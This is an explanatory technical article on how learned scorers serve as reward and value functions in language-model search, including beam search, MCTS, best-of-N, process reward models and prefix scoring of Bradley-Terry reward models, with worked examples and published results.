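# Using One Learned Model as Both Reward and Value Function in Language-Model Search

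## What do rewards and values do in a language model's search?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Without search, it produces a single answer. Inference-time search uses more computation on the same question. The language model writes the beginnings of several answers, and a scoring model scores each one. A search program then extends those with high scores, drops or postpones the rest, and eventually returns one of the finished answers. Researchers use it mostly for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where an early mistake can make the later steps wrong.

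In a language model's search, a value is a number that predicts how an unfinished answer will turn out, and a reward is a number that rates a finished one. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn to act from the payoffs they receive. Many search systems use one learned model to produce both numbers, which avoids training and running a second model. Whether sharing a model makes the search worse depends on what each number is supposed to measure and where in the search the program uses it.

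### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers to a question form a tree with the prompt at its root. Each inner node is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the steps written so far, and each leaf is a finished answer. A step can be a token, a sentence or a line of a derivation. The language model that proposes the next step is called the policy, or base model, and it determines how likely each branch is.

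*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) uses this picture to show how much a search can gain by returning to an earlier node. Suppose a solution needs n consecutive steps, and at each step the policy is equally likely to go right or hit a dead end. A single full attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, about one in a million for 20 steps, and k independent attempts multiply that chance by at most k. A program that keeps returning to the furthest good prefix needs two tries per step on average, or 40 for all 20 steps. To do this, the program must be able to tell a good prefix from a dead end.

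The true reward exists only at the leaves of the search tree. It measures the quality of a finished answer, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, so it can't directly score a half-written solution, which has no final answer to check. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) sets the reward to zero at every step except the last, because few tasks come with good labels for the intermediate steps.

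A value fills the gap. It is the true reward a prefix will earn on average if a stated policy writes the rest:

V(prefix) = E[true reward | prefix, the policy completes it]

When the reward is 0 or 1, the value of a prefix is the probability that the policy will complete it with a correct answer. This differs from the best reward still reachable from the prefix, which depends only on whether a correct ending exists, however unlikely the policy is to write it.

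*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The policy writes a string of H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and the string is correct if it contains no c. After h letters without a c, the value is (2/3)^(H−h). For a ten-letter string, the value is 0.017 at the start, 0.13 halfway and 0.67 with one letter to go. The best reachable reward is 1 at all three points. It separates prefixes that can still become correct strings from those that can't, but it doesn't rank the ones that can, and a search mostly needs help with that ranking.

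The definition specifies a policy because a prefix's value depends on which policy continues it. A stronger policy would finish more prefixes correctly, so the same text would have a higher value under it. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that this expected value describes the outcome after continuation, not the intrinsic quality of the prefix. Search is also a kind of stronger policy. A prefix that the base model would finish correctly one time in eight may do much better when a program samples many continuations and keeps the good ones.

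Researchers cannot compute the value exactly for a real language model, so they estimate it from rollouts, letting the policy finish the same prefix several times and checking the final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual formulas. A soft label is the share of completions that are correct, which estimates the value. A hard label is 1 if any completion is correct, which is closer to the best reachable reward. The two labels can differ greatly. In the letter example, the halfway prefix has a value of 0.13, but a hard label from eight completions would be 1 about two-thirds of the time.

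### One pass through the search

A scorer, or verifier, is a learned model that gives a number to a prefix or to a finished answer. A typical search uses it at some stages and not at others:

1. **Propose.** The policy writes one or more next steps from a prefix. The scorer plays no part yet.
2. **Score the prefixes.** The scorer gives each new prefix a number. This is the value role.
3. **Prune or back up.** The program discards prefixes with low scores, or passes the scores back to earlier nodes so that they affect where it looks next. This is still the value role.
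4. **Finish.** The program repeats the first three stages until it has some complete answers.
5. **Choose.** The scorer gives each finished answer a number, and the program uses those numbers to pick one. This is the reward role.

*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that contains the whole loop. It selects a promising node, samples one more step from the policy, scores the result and adds that score to a running average at every ancestor. Once it has enough finished answers, it returns the one with the highest score from the same scorer. A finished answer's score therefore steers the rest of the search through the ancestors' averages, and later determines the final choice.

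Best-of-N is the simplest procedure. The policy writes N complete answers independently, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The scorer doesn't guide the writing, so it acts only as a reward function. In a common variation, the program adds up the scores of answers that reach the same final result and returns the result with the largest total, so ten mediocre scores for "42" can beat one excellent score for "17". *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used this variation for all its searches.

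Beam search uses scores at every step to choose which partial answers to continue. In Snell and colleagues' version with a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the policy writes 16 first steps, the scorer rates them, and the program keeps the best four. The policy then writes four continuations of each, for 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the answers are complete or 40 rounds have passed. The scorer serves as the value function in every round and as the reward function at the end. Pruning is permanent, so if the only sound prefix ranks fifth in some round, the search cannot recover it.

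Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the tree and can return to a branch it has neglected. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, divide it into selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. To select, the program walks down from the root, at each node taking the branch with the largest

Q + c·√(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average score so far, n the number of visits to the branch, N the number of visits to its parent, and c a constant that sets how much the program explores. Take c = 0.5 and a parent with 12 visits. A branch with an average of 0.6 after ten visits gets 0.85, while one with an average of 0.5 after two visits gets 1.06, so the program tries the less visited branch even though its average is lower. It then adds a new node, estimates how good that node is, and updates the averages on the path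 back to the root. In classic MCTS the estimate comes from playing the sequence out to the end. Many language-model versions save that expense and use the scorer's number for the new prefix, which puts the value role at the centre of the procedure.

The procedures differ considerably in how many tokens they use. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, Xu and colleagues measured average accuracies over four benchmarks of 39.6% with no search, 54.3% for best-of-N, 56.9% for beam search and 56.1% for MCTS. Compared with best-of-N, beam search used about a third fewer tokens and MCTS used more than four times as many. Their own algorithm reached 62.4% with 41% more tokens than best-of-N.

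### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a scorer trained on whether finished answers are right. A process reward model (PRM) rates each step of an answer. The name PRM is confusing because researchers use it for two kinds of scorer that measure different things.

Some PRMs estimate whether the steps so far are correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses this definition and notes in a footnote that other authors define PRMs as something like value functions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a strict version of the correctness definition, in which once a prefix contains an error, every continuation of it also counts as wrong.

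Other PRMs predict eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given everything up to that step, which is the same as the value. Any PRM trained on rollout labels tends to learn this probability, even if its makers intended something else. *SCAN* (2025) states that such a scorer estimates only how likely the model that wrote the completions is to reach the right answer.

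The two meanings can disagree on the same prefix. If the policy makes an arithmetic slip in step three but tends to notice and repair it later, the prefix is incorrect but has a high value. A correct prefix can have a value close to zero if the policy has set up a very hard problem without a mistake but has almost no chance of finishing it. The two meanings can still disagree at the leaf, since a solution may reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

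Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared scorers trained on the same set of about 860,000 solutions, with the steps labelled either by rollouts or by a large language model that checked each one. The scorer trained on rollout labels was slightly better at choosing among eight finished answers (65.9% correct against 65.3%), but clearly worse at finding the first wrong step, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, out of 100) of 40.1 against 46.5. The difference in choosing answers is too small to support a conclusion, especially as a plain majority vote got 66.2%. The difference in finding errors is stronger evidence, and it is in the direction expected from the definitions.

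What a PRM's step scores mean also affects how to combine them into one score for a finished answer. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, multiplying the scores gives the probability that every step is correct. If each score forecasts the final result, the last one is the natural choice because it takes the whole answer into account. Snell and colleagues trained their PRM on rollouts and found that using the last score worked best of the methods they tried. Under either rule, best-of-N uses the step scores only to judge complete answers, so the PRM acts only as a reward function.

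### Three ways to supply the two numbers

The simplest arrangement is one network with one output. In *KARL* (2026), a system for training agents that search for information, a small language model with 4 billion parameters predicts the probability of success from any partial transcript. At each step, the agent writes several candidate continuations and the program keeps the one with the highest prediction. After N such runs, the program uses the same network as the outcome reward model, either to pick the best transcript or to weight a vote among them. The network is a shared scorer, meaning that it fills both the value role and the reward role in the same search. Snell and colleagues' beam search and Xu and colleagues' algorithm also use shared scorers.

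In some experiments, Xu and colleagues have the policy score its own work by asking it whether the existing reasoning is correct. A "Yes" with probability 0.9 becomes a score of 0.9, and a "No" with probability 0.9 becomes −0.9. The question is about correctness so far, but the search uses the score to choose where to look next. The confusion over PRMs can therefore extend to both roles of a shared scorer.

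One network can also output the reward and the value separately. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) attaches two small output layers, called heads, to the same language model. The reward head is trained on labels for whether each step is correct, and the value head on estimates of later success. The heads share nearly all their parameters, so they are far from independent. Chen and colleagues then add the reward to a weighted value, and use this single score both to guide beam search and to choose an answer in best-of-N.

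Separately trained models can divide the work more cleanly, with one guiding the search and another choosing the answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems with dedicated value and reward models, but separate training doesn't guarantee separate roles. One of those systems, AlphaLLM, rates each node by a weighted sum of a value, a PRM score and an ORM score. To know whether a search has a shared scorer, one therefore has to trace which scores each stage uses rather than just count the models.

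### Two harms to keep apart

An imperfect scorer can misestimate how good the chosen answer is, and it can lead the program to choose a worse answer than it could have. Either problem can occur without the other. Adding 0.2 to the score of every finished answer doesn't change which answer best-of-N returns, but it misleads anyone who reads the score as a probability of being correct. If a scorer gives 0.5 to every answer on a set of problems where half the answers are correct, its estimates are right on average, but its choices are no better than random.

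A wrong estimate matters whenever a decision depends on the number itself. Snell and colleagues, for instance, predicted how hard a question was by averaging their scorer's final scores over many sampled answers, then chose a search method based on that prediction. In such a system, an inflated score makes a hard question look easy.

A scorer in the value role can rule out a correct answer long before the last stage. If it prunes every prefix that would have led to one, even a perfect judge at the end would have to return a wrong answer. Snell and colleagues found that beam search did better than best-of-N at small budgets but often fell below it at large ones, which they attribute to the search exploiting errors in the scorer. They measured accuracy, which reflects the harm done by bad choices but not how far the scores of the chosen answers were from the truth.

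## When does one training target give both a reward and a value?

One scorer can give both a correct reward and a correct value if developers train it to predict whether the final answer will be correct. They sample many solutions from the policy, check each final answer, and label the finished solution and all its prefixes 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. They then fit the scorer to these labels by squared error. The best-fitting score is the probability of a correct final answer given the text so far. For a prefix, this probability is the value. For a finished solution, the answer is already fixed, so the probability is 1 or 0, which is the reward.

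*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proves this result in a few lines.

### The best fit is an average

Suppose the policy writes n solutions to a question. Let yᵢ be 1 if solution i reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Every prefix x of solution i gets the label yᵢ, and the training loss is the sum of (f(x) − yᵢ)² over all solutions and all their prefixes, where f(x) is the scorer's output for x.

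Several solutions may begin with the same prefix. If m of them start with x, and k of those m are correct, the part of the loss that depends on f(x) is

k·(f(x) − 1)² + (m − k)·f(x)²

The derivative is 2m·f(x) − 2k, which is zero when f(x) = k/m. The best score for a prefix is therefore the share of its sampled completions that succeeded. As the number of samples grows, this share approaches P(correct | x).

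Take ten solutions to an algebra question, of which four are correct:

| Text so far | Solutions that begin this way | Correct ones | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Factor the equation | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Factor it, then solve each factor | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Factor it, then guess a root | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expand the equation | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Three of the six copies of "factor the equation" are labeled 1 and three are labeled 0. Although no copy is labeled 0.5, a score of 0.5 gives a total squared error of 1.5, compared with 1.56 for a score of 0.6 and 3 for a score of 0 or 1. The scorer is also consistent, because its scores average correctly up the tree. Six solutions in ten factor and four expand, so the root's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

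Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, also has its minimum at k/m, but absolute error does not. For the prefix with three successes in four, absolute error is smallest at a score of 1, so a scorer trained with it would not distinguish a likely success from a certain one.

### From token-level verifiers to guided search

Two years before the proof, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a scorer of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. Their verifier predicted after every token whether the final answer would be right, and they trained it with a squared-error loss. They noted that this "can be viewed as a token-level value function", but they used it only as a reward, to choose among finished answers.

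The extra predictions helped with that choice. The token-level verifier learned more slowly than one that made a single prediction per finished solution, but it then overtook the solution-level verifier and kept improving while the other began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that predicting at every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the solution-level verifier nearly caught up, so much of the benefit seems to have come from reducing overfitting. The experiment didn't test whether the scores on prefixes were good values.

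With 100 candidates per problem, a 6-billion-parameter policy and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer. Accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They published a few hand-picked solutions with the verifier's score at each token. In one, the policy reached the right answer by faulty reasoning and the verifier gave it a low score. They counted this in the verifier's favour, although the low score was an error according to the verifier's own training label.

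Yu and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training question and trained an outcome-supervised value model (OVM) on the results. They used its prefix scores to guide beam search and then used it to pick the final answer, so it was a shared scorer. They also used it for plain best-of-N. Both procedures use the same scorer, so any difference in accuracy comes from adding the value role. They tested on GSM8K and the Game of 24, in which the solver must combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

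| Task and policy | One answer, no search | Samples | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7B | 38.6% | 20 | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| | | 100 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 58.4% | 20 | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| | | 100 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Game of 24, Llama2-7B | 11.0% | 20 | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| | | 100 | 95.3% | 98.3% |

Guidance helped most when samples were few and the policy was weak. Yu and colleagues report the best beam width for each budget, which makes beam search look a little better than it is. In the Game of 24 with 100 samples, only three of the eight widths did better than best-of-100. At width 1, 84% of the final candidates were correct, but accuracy was also only 84% because all the candidates for each problem came from one surviving prefix. At width 25, only 19% of the final candidates were correct, yet the scorer found a correct one for 98% of the problems.

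To test whether a search needs values or only a check that the steps are correct, they also trained a process reward model on whether each step was logically valid. In the Game of 24, nearly any calculation is valid, including one that makes 24 unreachable, and labels for validity agreed with labels for usefulness on only 57% of steps. With 20 samples and a beam width of 4, the validity scorer solved 24% of the problems and the OVM solved 79%. The validity scorer had reached 60% when it only chose among finished answers generated without guidance, so using it to guide the search made performance much worse. In GSM8K, the two kinds of label agreed on 98.6% of steps, and the two scorers guided the search equally well. This is good evidence that the training target made the difference, because the policy, the sampled solutions and the training settings were the same.

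### What the proof assumes

The proof covers only labeled text. A reward model trained only on finished answers has no target for a prefix, so it could give a prefix any score without changing its training loss.

It also assumes enough data, and a network flexible enough to fit the averages. For a short prefix, k/m may be calculated from dozens of solutions. A long prefix usually occurs once, so its label is 0 or 1, and a scorer that fitted the training set perfectly would only memorise it. The scorer can approach the true probability only by giving similar prefixes similar scores. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that outcome labels may need a considerably larger dataset than step labels, and they did not test how their value model handles unfamiliar kinds of problem.

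*Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does the averaging before training. Suppose three sampled solutions share an opening and one of them is correct. Each token of the opening gets the label 1/3. If two of the three continue together, including the correct one, the tokens they share get 1/2. Once a solution separates from the others, its remaining tokens get 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

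Outcome labels and the averaged labels used by Lee and colleagues have the same best fit, because replacing the labels on identical prefixes with their average changes the total squared error only by a constant. Lee and colleagues argue that averaged labels train a scorer on prefixes directly and outcome labels do so only indirectly, but the algebra doesn't support a difference in principle. Averaging can still make training less noisy, and they measured a small improvement. The typical error of the scorer's values fell from 0.281 to 0.258 with Mistral 7B, and from 0.247 to 0.241 with a version fine-tuned on more mathematics. They estimated the true values from counts over 256 solutions per problem, so some of the remaining error is noise in those estimates.

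Averaged labels affected accuracy differently on the two benchmarks. On 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, beam search improved from 36.8% to 39.3% with one policy and from 42.4% to 45.0% with another, while best-of-256 rose by 1 point with the first policy and fell by 0.4 with the second. On GSM8K, both procedures improved with all four policies, best-of-256 by 0.6 to 2.7 points and beam search by 0.7 to 1.0. The larger of the two beam search gains on MATH is only about 13 problems, so these results don't establish whether averaged labels help more with guiding a search or judging finished answers.

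Finally, the learned values are specific to the policy that wrote the training solutions. *GLoRe* (2024) describes an outcome reward model as an estimate of how often that policy reaches a correct answer when it continues from a given prefix. The paper distinguishes this from the optimal value, which is the value under the best possible policy. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the optimal value for reasoning problems as 1 for a prefix with no mistakes, because an ideal solver could always finish it correctly, and 0 for a prefix with a mistake that will make the final answer wrong.

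Confusing a score for step correctness with a value leads to complaints about errors that don't exist. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) calls outcome-trained scores overly pessimistic on intermediate steps, because a later mistake can hide that the earlier steps were right. That is a fair objection to a score for step correctness, but not to a value, which can rightly be low even when every step so far is correct.

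### When a search replaces the policy

Even a scorer with no errors can misdirect a search, because its values measure how well the policy does when it finishes an answer without help from the search.

Consider two prefixes. From prefix A, every continuation has a 60% chance of success, and nothing in the text shows which ones will succeed. From prefix B, half of the possible next steps lead to certain success and half to certain failure, and the scorer can tell them apart. The correct values under the policy are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The chances of success under various procedures are:

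| What happens next | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes one completion | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The policy writes two next steps and the program keeps the better | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The policy writes four next steps and the program keeps the best | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| The policy writes two full completions and a perfect judge picks one | 0.84 | 0.75 |

A beam search that keeps one prefix will keep A. If it then samples four next steps at a time, it has given up a 94% chance of success for a 60% one. Training the scorer on more data from the same policy can't fix this, because its scores of 0.6 and 0.5 are already correct.

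The order reverses again in the last row of the table, where a perfect judge of finished answers recognises A's hidden successes and A becomes the better choice. The value of a prefix in a search therefore depends on the policy, the number of continuations the program will sample, and the differences the scorer can recognise later. Changing the scorer also changes the values it should predict.

The reward, unlike the value, does not depend on how a solution will be continued, because a finished answer has no continuation. The answer is equally correct whether the policy wrote it in one pass or a search assembled it from many fragments. A shared scorer trained on the policy's own solutions therefore has the right target for a reward but, once the program searches further, a somewhat wrong target for a value.

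### Sampling from a tilted distribution

Some programs aim for a varied sample of good answers instead of the single best one. They start from the policy's distribution and tilt it towards high rewards, so that an answer's probability is proportional to

(policy's probability of the answer) × exp(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward and β sets how close the sampler stays to the policy. A large β barely changes the distribution, while a small one concentrates it on the best answers.

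To draw such an answer step by step, the program must multiply the policy's probability of each next step by the average of exp(r/β) over the policy's completions of that step. Expressed on the scale of the rewards, the value it needs is

V_β(prefix) = β log E[exp(r/β) | prefix]

This number is never below the ordinary value E[r | prefix]. It approaches that value as β grows and approaches the highest reachable reward as β shrinks.

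When every reward is 0 or 1, the ordinary value is the probability of success p, and the tilted value V_β is β log(1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1)). This rises with p, so the two values rank prefixes in the same order, and a program can convert one into the other. With graded rewards, the rankings can differ. Suppose one prefix always earns a reward of 0.6, while another earns 1 or 0 with equal chances. Their ordinary values are 0.6 and 0.5. With β = 2 the uncertain prefix has a tilted value of 0.56 and still ranks lower, but with β = 1 its tilted value is 0.62 and it ranks higher. The tilted value can't be computed from the average reward alone, because it also depends on how the rewards spread around that average.

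A single scorer can still supply both the reward and the value if its training target for every prefix is exp(r/β) instead of r. By the same derivation, the best fit is E[exp(r/β) | prefix], and β times its logarithm is the tilted value. On a finished answer, this formula gives r. The new target is hard to fit because, with β = 0.1, a correct answer has a label of about 22,000 and a wrong one has a label of 1, so rare successes dominate the squared error.

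### Labels from repeated completions

Outcome labels rate each prefix by one sampled ending. Monte Carlo labelling instead uses several rollouts from the same prefix, which give a better estimate of its value. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) brought this method into wide use. It used a 7-billion-parameter model, called the completer, to finish each prefix eight times. After the last step nothing remains to complete, so the label is whether the answer is right, and one target again gives both the reward and the value.

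Estimating these values takes a lot of compute, because each step of each solution needs its own set of completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the compute by using binary search to find the first mistake. The program generates completions from the solution's middle step. If none reaches the correct answer, the mistake is probably in the first half, so the program searches there next. Otherwise it searches the second half. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of completions instead of 16, but most of its steps never get their own value.

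Wang and colleagues trained their scorer on hard labels, which are 1 if any of the eight completions is correct, mainly because these suited a standard language-model training program. If V is the completer's chance of success from a prefix, the best fit to these labels is 1 − (1 − V)⁸ rather than V. This is the value of a search that writes eight completions and has a perfect judge choose one. It ranks prefixes in the same order as V but gives good prefixes nearly equal scores, so that a V of 0.5 becomes 0.996 and a V of 0.9 is almost indistinguishable from 1.

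The completer was also often a much weaker model than the policy whose answers Wang and colleagues scored. They used their scorer to choose among 256 finished answers from models with 34 to 70 billion parameters, and it beat an outcome reward model by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH problems. These results support using the scorer as a reward function, but they don't show that a 7-billion-parameter model's chances of success are the right guide for searching with a model ten times larger.

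### Noise in the labels

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, analyse the share of correct completions, the soft label, as a coin-tossing problem. With N independent completions, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the label is correct on average and its variance is

V(1 − V) / N

When a prefix with a value of 0.5 is labeled from eight completions, the label's standard deviation is 0.18. Two prefixes with that value will often get labels as far apart as 3/8 and 5/8. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many completions. Sun and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same completions has a lower variance.

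*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) warns that soft labels underestimate the value when a weak policy faces hard problems. The typical label can be too low even when the average is right. If one in 100 completions of a prefix succeeds, a sample of eight has a 92% chance of containing no successes, which gives a label of 0. In the other 8% of cases the label is at least 0.125, far above the true value of 0.01. A scorer that sees enough similar prefixes can learn the average.

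The completions of one prefix contain no more information, so Sun and colleagues also use information from the next step. A prefix's value is the average value of its possible next steps, so they blend its label with the next step's label, choosing the weights to reduce the estimated variance. If no blend would help, they keep the original label. In their simulation, labels from eight completions with blending were about as precise as labels from ten without it.

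Less noisy labels improved accuracy modestly. With a scorer built on a DeepSeek mathematics model, accuracy on MATH problems rose from 23.6% to 25.8% for best-of-32 and from 46.4% to 47.2% for beam search. With a Qwen-based scorer, best-of-32 stayed at 29.0% and beam search rose from 56.4% to 57.8%. Coverage was 40.4% at 32 samples, so best-of-32 still missed many correct answers that the policy had written, even with the better scorers.

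Sun and colleagues conclude that the error in these labels comes mainly from variance rather than bias. That holds when the labels estimate the value under the model that writes the completions. As estimates of the value under a search, the same labels can be biased, and more completions won't remove the bias. Even with a million completions, A's label would still be 0.6 and B's would be 0.5.

### Labels from the search itself

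The direct way to learn a prefix's value in a search is to run the search from that prefix and measure how often it succeeds. A search that samples four next steps at a time succeeds 94% of the time from prefix B, and a scorer trained on those outcomes will score B above A. The new scorer then changes which branches the search explores, so the labels go out of date and the researchers have to repeat the process. They also need problems with known answers, because if the old scorer graded the outcomes, its mistakes would end up in the new scorer's training labels.

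Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) built a training loop of this kind in *ReST-MCTS*. In each round, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search searches for solutions to problems with known answers. The program counts a step as good if some path through it in the finished tree reaches the right answer. It then computes labels for the prefixes on or near the successful paths. These labels train the next scorer, and the correct solutions train the next policy.

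The labels, however, mix progress with correctness, so they are not success probabilities. Zhang, Zhoubian and their co-authors define a "quality value" that starts at 0 and, after each good step, rises by an equal share of the distance to 1. On a correct four-step solution the values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A bad step lowers the value, so a solution that goes wrong only at its fourth step ends at 0.625. The first step of a correct four-step solution gets 0.25 even if the policy always succeeds from there, which would make its true value 1.

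The quality value can still serve as both reward and value function, because only a correct finished answer can reach 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the separate reward model that earlier tree searches had used to choose the answer. With a target of this kind, however, the score is no longer a probability. A wrong finished answer has a true reward of 0, but its target here can be 0.625. The targets still rank right answers above wrong ones, but a program that averages them or treats them as chances of success will get the wrong result.

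On MATH, the search didn't consistently beat a majority vote that used the same number of tokens after the first round. After further rounds, it reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for the vote. The policy and the scorer had both been learning from the search, so the improvement can't be credited to the new value labels alone. A cleaner test would hold the policy fixed and compare two scorers in the same search, one trained on labels from the policy's own completions and the other on labels from the search.

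## When does a reward model misjudge unfinished answers?

Outcome labels give every prefix a training target, but many reward models learn from comparisons that don't. In these comparisons, people mark the better of two finished answers to the same prompt. Developers use them for qualities like helpfulness, which have no answer key.

### Learning from pairs of finished answers

The standard loss for comparisons comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into chances of winning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

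P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Scores of 3 and 1 give A an 88% chance of winning, and so do scores of 103 and 101, because the formula uses only the difference. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary and can change from prompt to prompt.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model trained this way on full answers may give any score at all to a prefix. Their proof treats an answer's score as a running total of contributions from its tokens. The loss depends on the final total, and infinitely many sets of contributions add up to it. For a four-token answer with a score of 2, these three models have the same training loss:

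| | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Rashid and colleagues use Model 2 as their example. If every prefix of every answer scores 0, all the candidates for the next token tie, and the policy generates text exactly as it would without guidance until the last token. The loss also allows harmful solutions, such as prefix scores that run opposite to the final ones. A beam search using those scores would throw away the best openings.

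The theorem describes what the loss permits, which may be far from what a trained network does. A network uses the same parameters for prefixes and finished answers and tends to score similar text similarly, so it may well score a prefix as if it were a short answer that stops abruptly. That score could be loosely related to the prefix's value, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

Rashid and colleagues also ran a small check with people. They took 40 pairs of summaries, cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. A full-answer reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole summaries, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than chance. This is weak evidence because there were only ten pairs at each length, and people may also be poor at judging a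 quarter of a summary.

### Guiding a policy with each kind of scorer

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use a full-answer reward model directly on prefixes. At each position, the program takes the policy's most likely next tokens, usually ten, and gives each one the score

policy's score for the token + w × reward model's score for the text so far, including the token

The method then keeps the token with the highest sum, or samples one. On a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, it raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the policy's most likely token. The same reward model guided the writing and scored the answers, so the gain shows that guidance had some effect on the final scores, but not that people would like the answers more. The percentage also means little because the zero of a Bradley-Terry scale is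 arbitrary. A rise from 5 to 6 is 20%, but if 10 is added to every score, the same rise is under 7%. Better evidence comes from GPT-4, which rated the guided answers as equally good or better in 64% of comparisons.

The average reward rose with the weight w up to a point and then fell, so heavier use of the reward model eventually produced answers that the same model scored lower. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward. The fall alone doesn't show that arbitrary prefix scores were the cause, because Rashid and colleagues saw a similar fall with a scorer that they had trained on prefixes.

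*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains a separate prefix scorer to match the value under the base model, and it does this in two ways. CD-FUDGE has the base model finish each answer and fits the prefix scores to the final reward by squared error. The conditional-mean argument applies here too, with a learned reward in place of an answer key. CD-Q fits each prefix's score to the average score of its possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the reward only at the end of the answer.

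Rashid and colleagues' method, PARGS, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but applies it to prefixes. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the first i tokens of A count as preferred to the first i tokens of B. The scores depend on what usually followed such prefixes in the preference data, so they reflect the writers of those answers more than the policy that the program will guide. But developers can use the scorer with a new policy without retraining it, whereas controlled decoding needs new completions for each policy.

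According to a lemma in the paper, with unlimited data the difference between two prefixes' scores would give the exact probability that one prefix's answer beats the other's. The lemma needs a further assumption, because one number per prefix can't always reproduce the win rates. Suppose prefix A always leads to an answer that scores 0, prefix B always leads to one that scores 1, and prefix C is equally likely to lead to one that scores 10 or −10. C wins half its comparisons with A and half with B, so its score should equal both A's and B's. But B beats A 73% of the time, so A and B need different scores.

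The experiments compared the methods by average reward on 100 samples per task. The judge was a full-answer reward model, different from the one that guided PARGS:

| Method | What scores the prefixes | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Nothing | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | Value model | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | Full-answer reward model | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
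| PARGS | Prefix-trained reward model | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | Nothing | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries and helped slightly with general instructions. In dialogue, the difference from ARGS was well within the noise. Some of PARGS's advantage also comes from sampling tokens, whereas ARGS picks them greedily. When both methods chose tokens greedily, PARGS scored 2.06 on summaries and tied with ARGS in dialogue.

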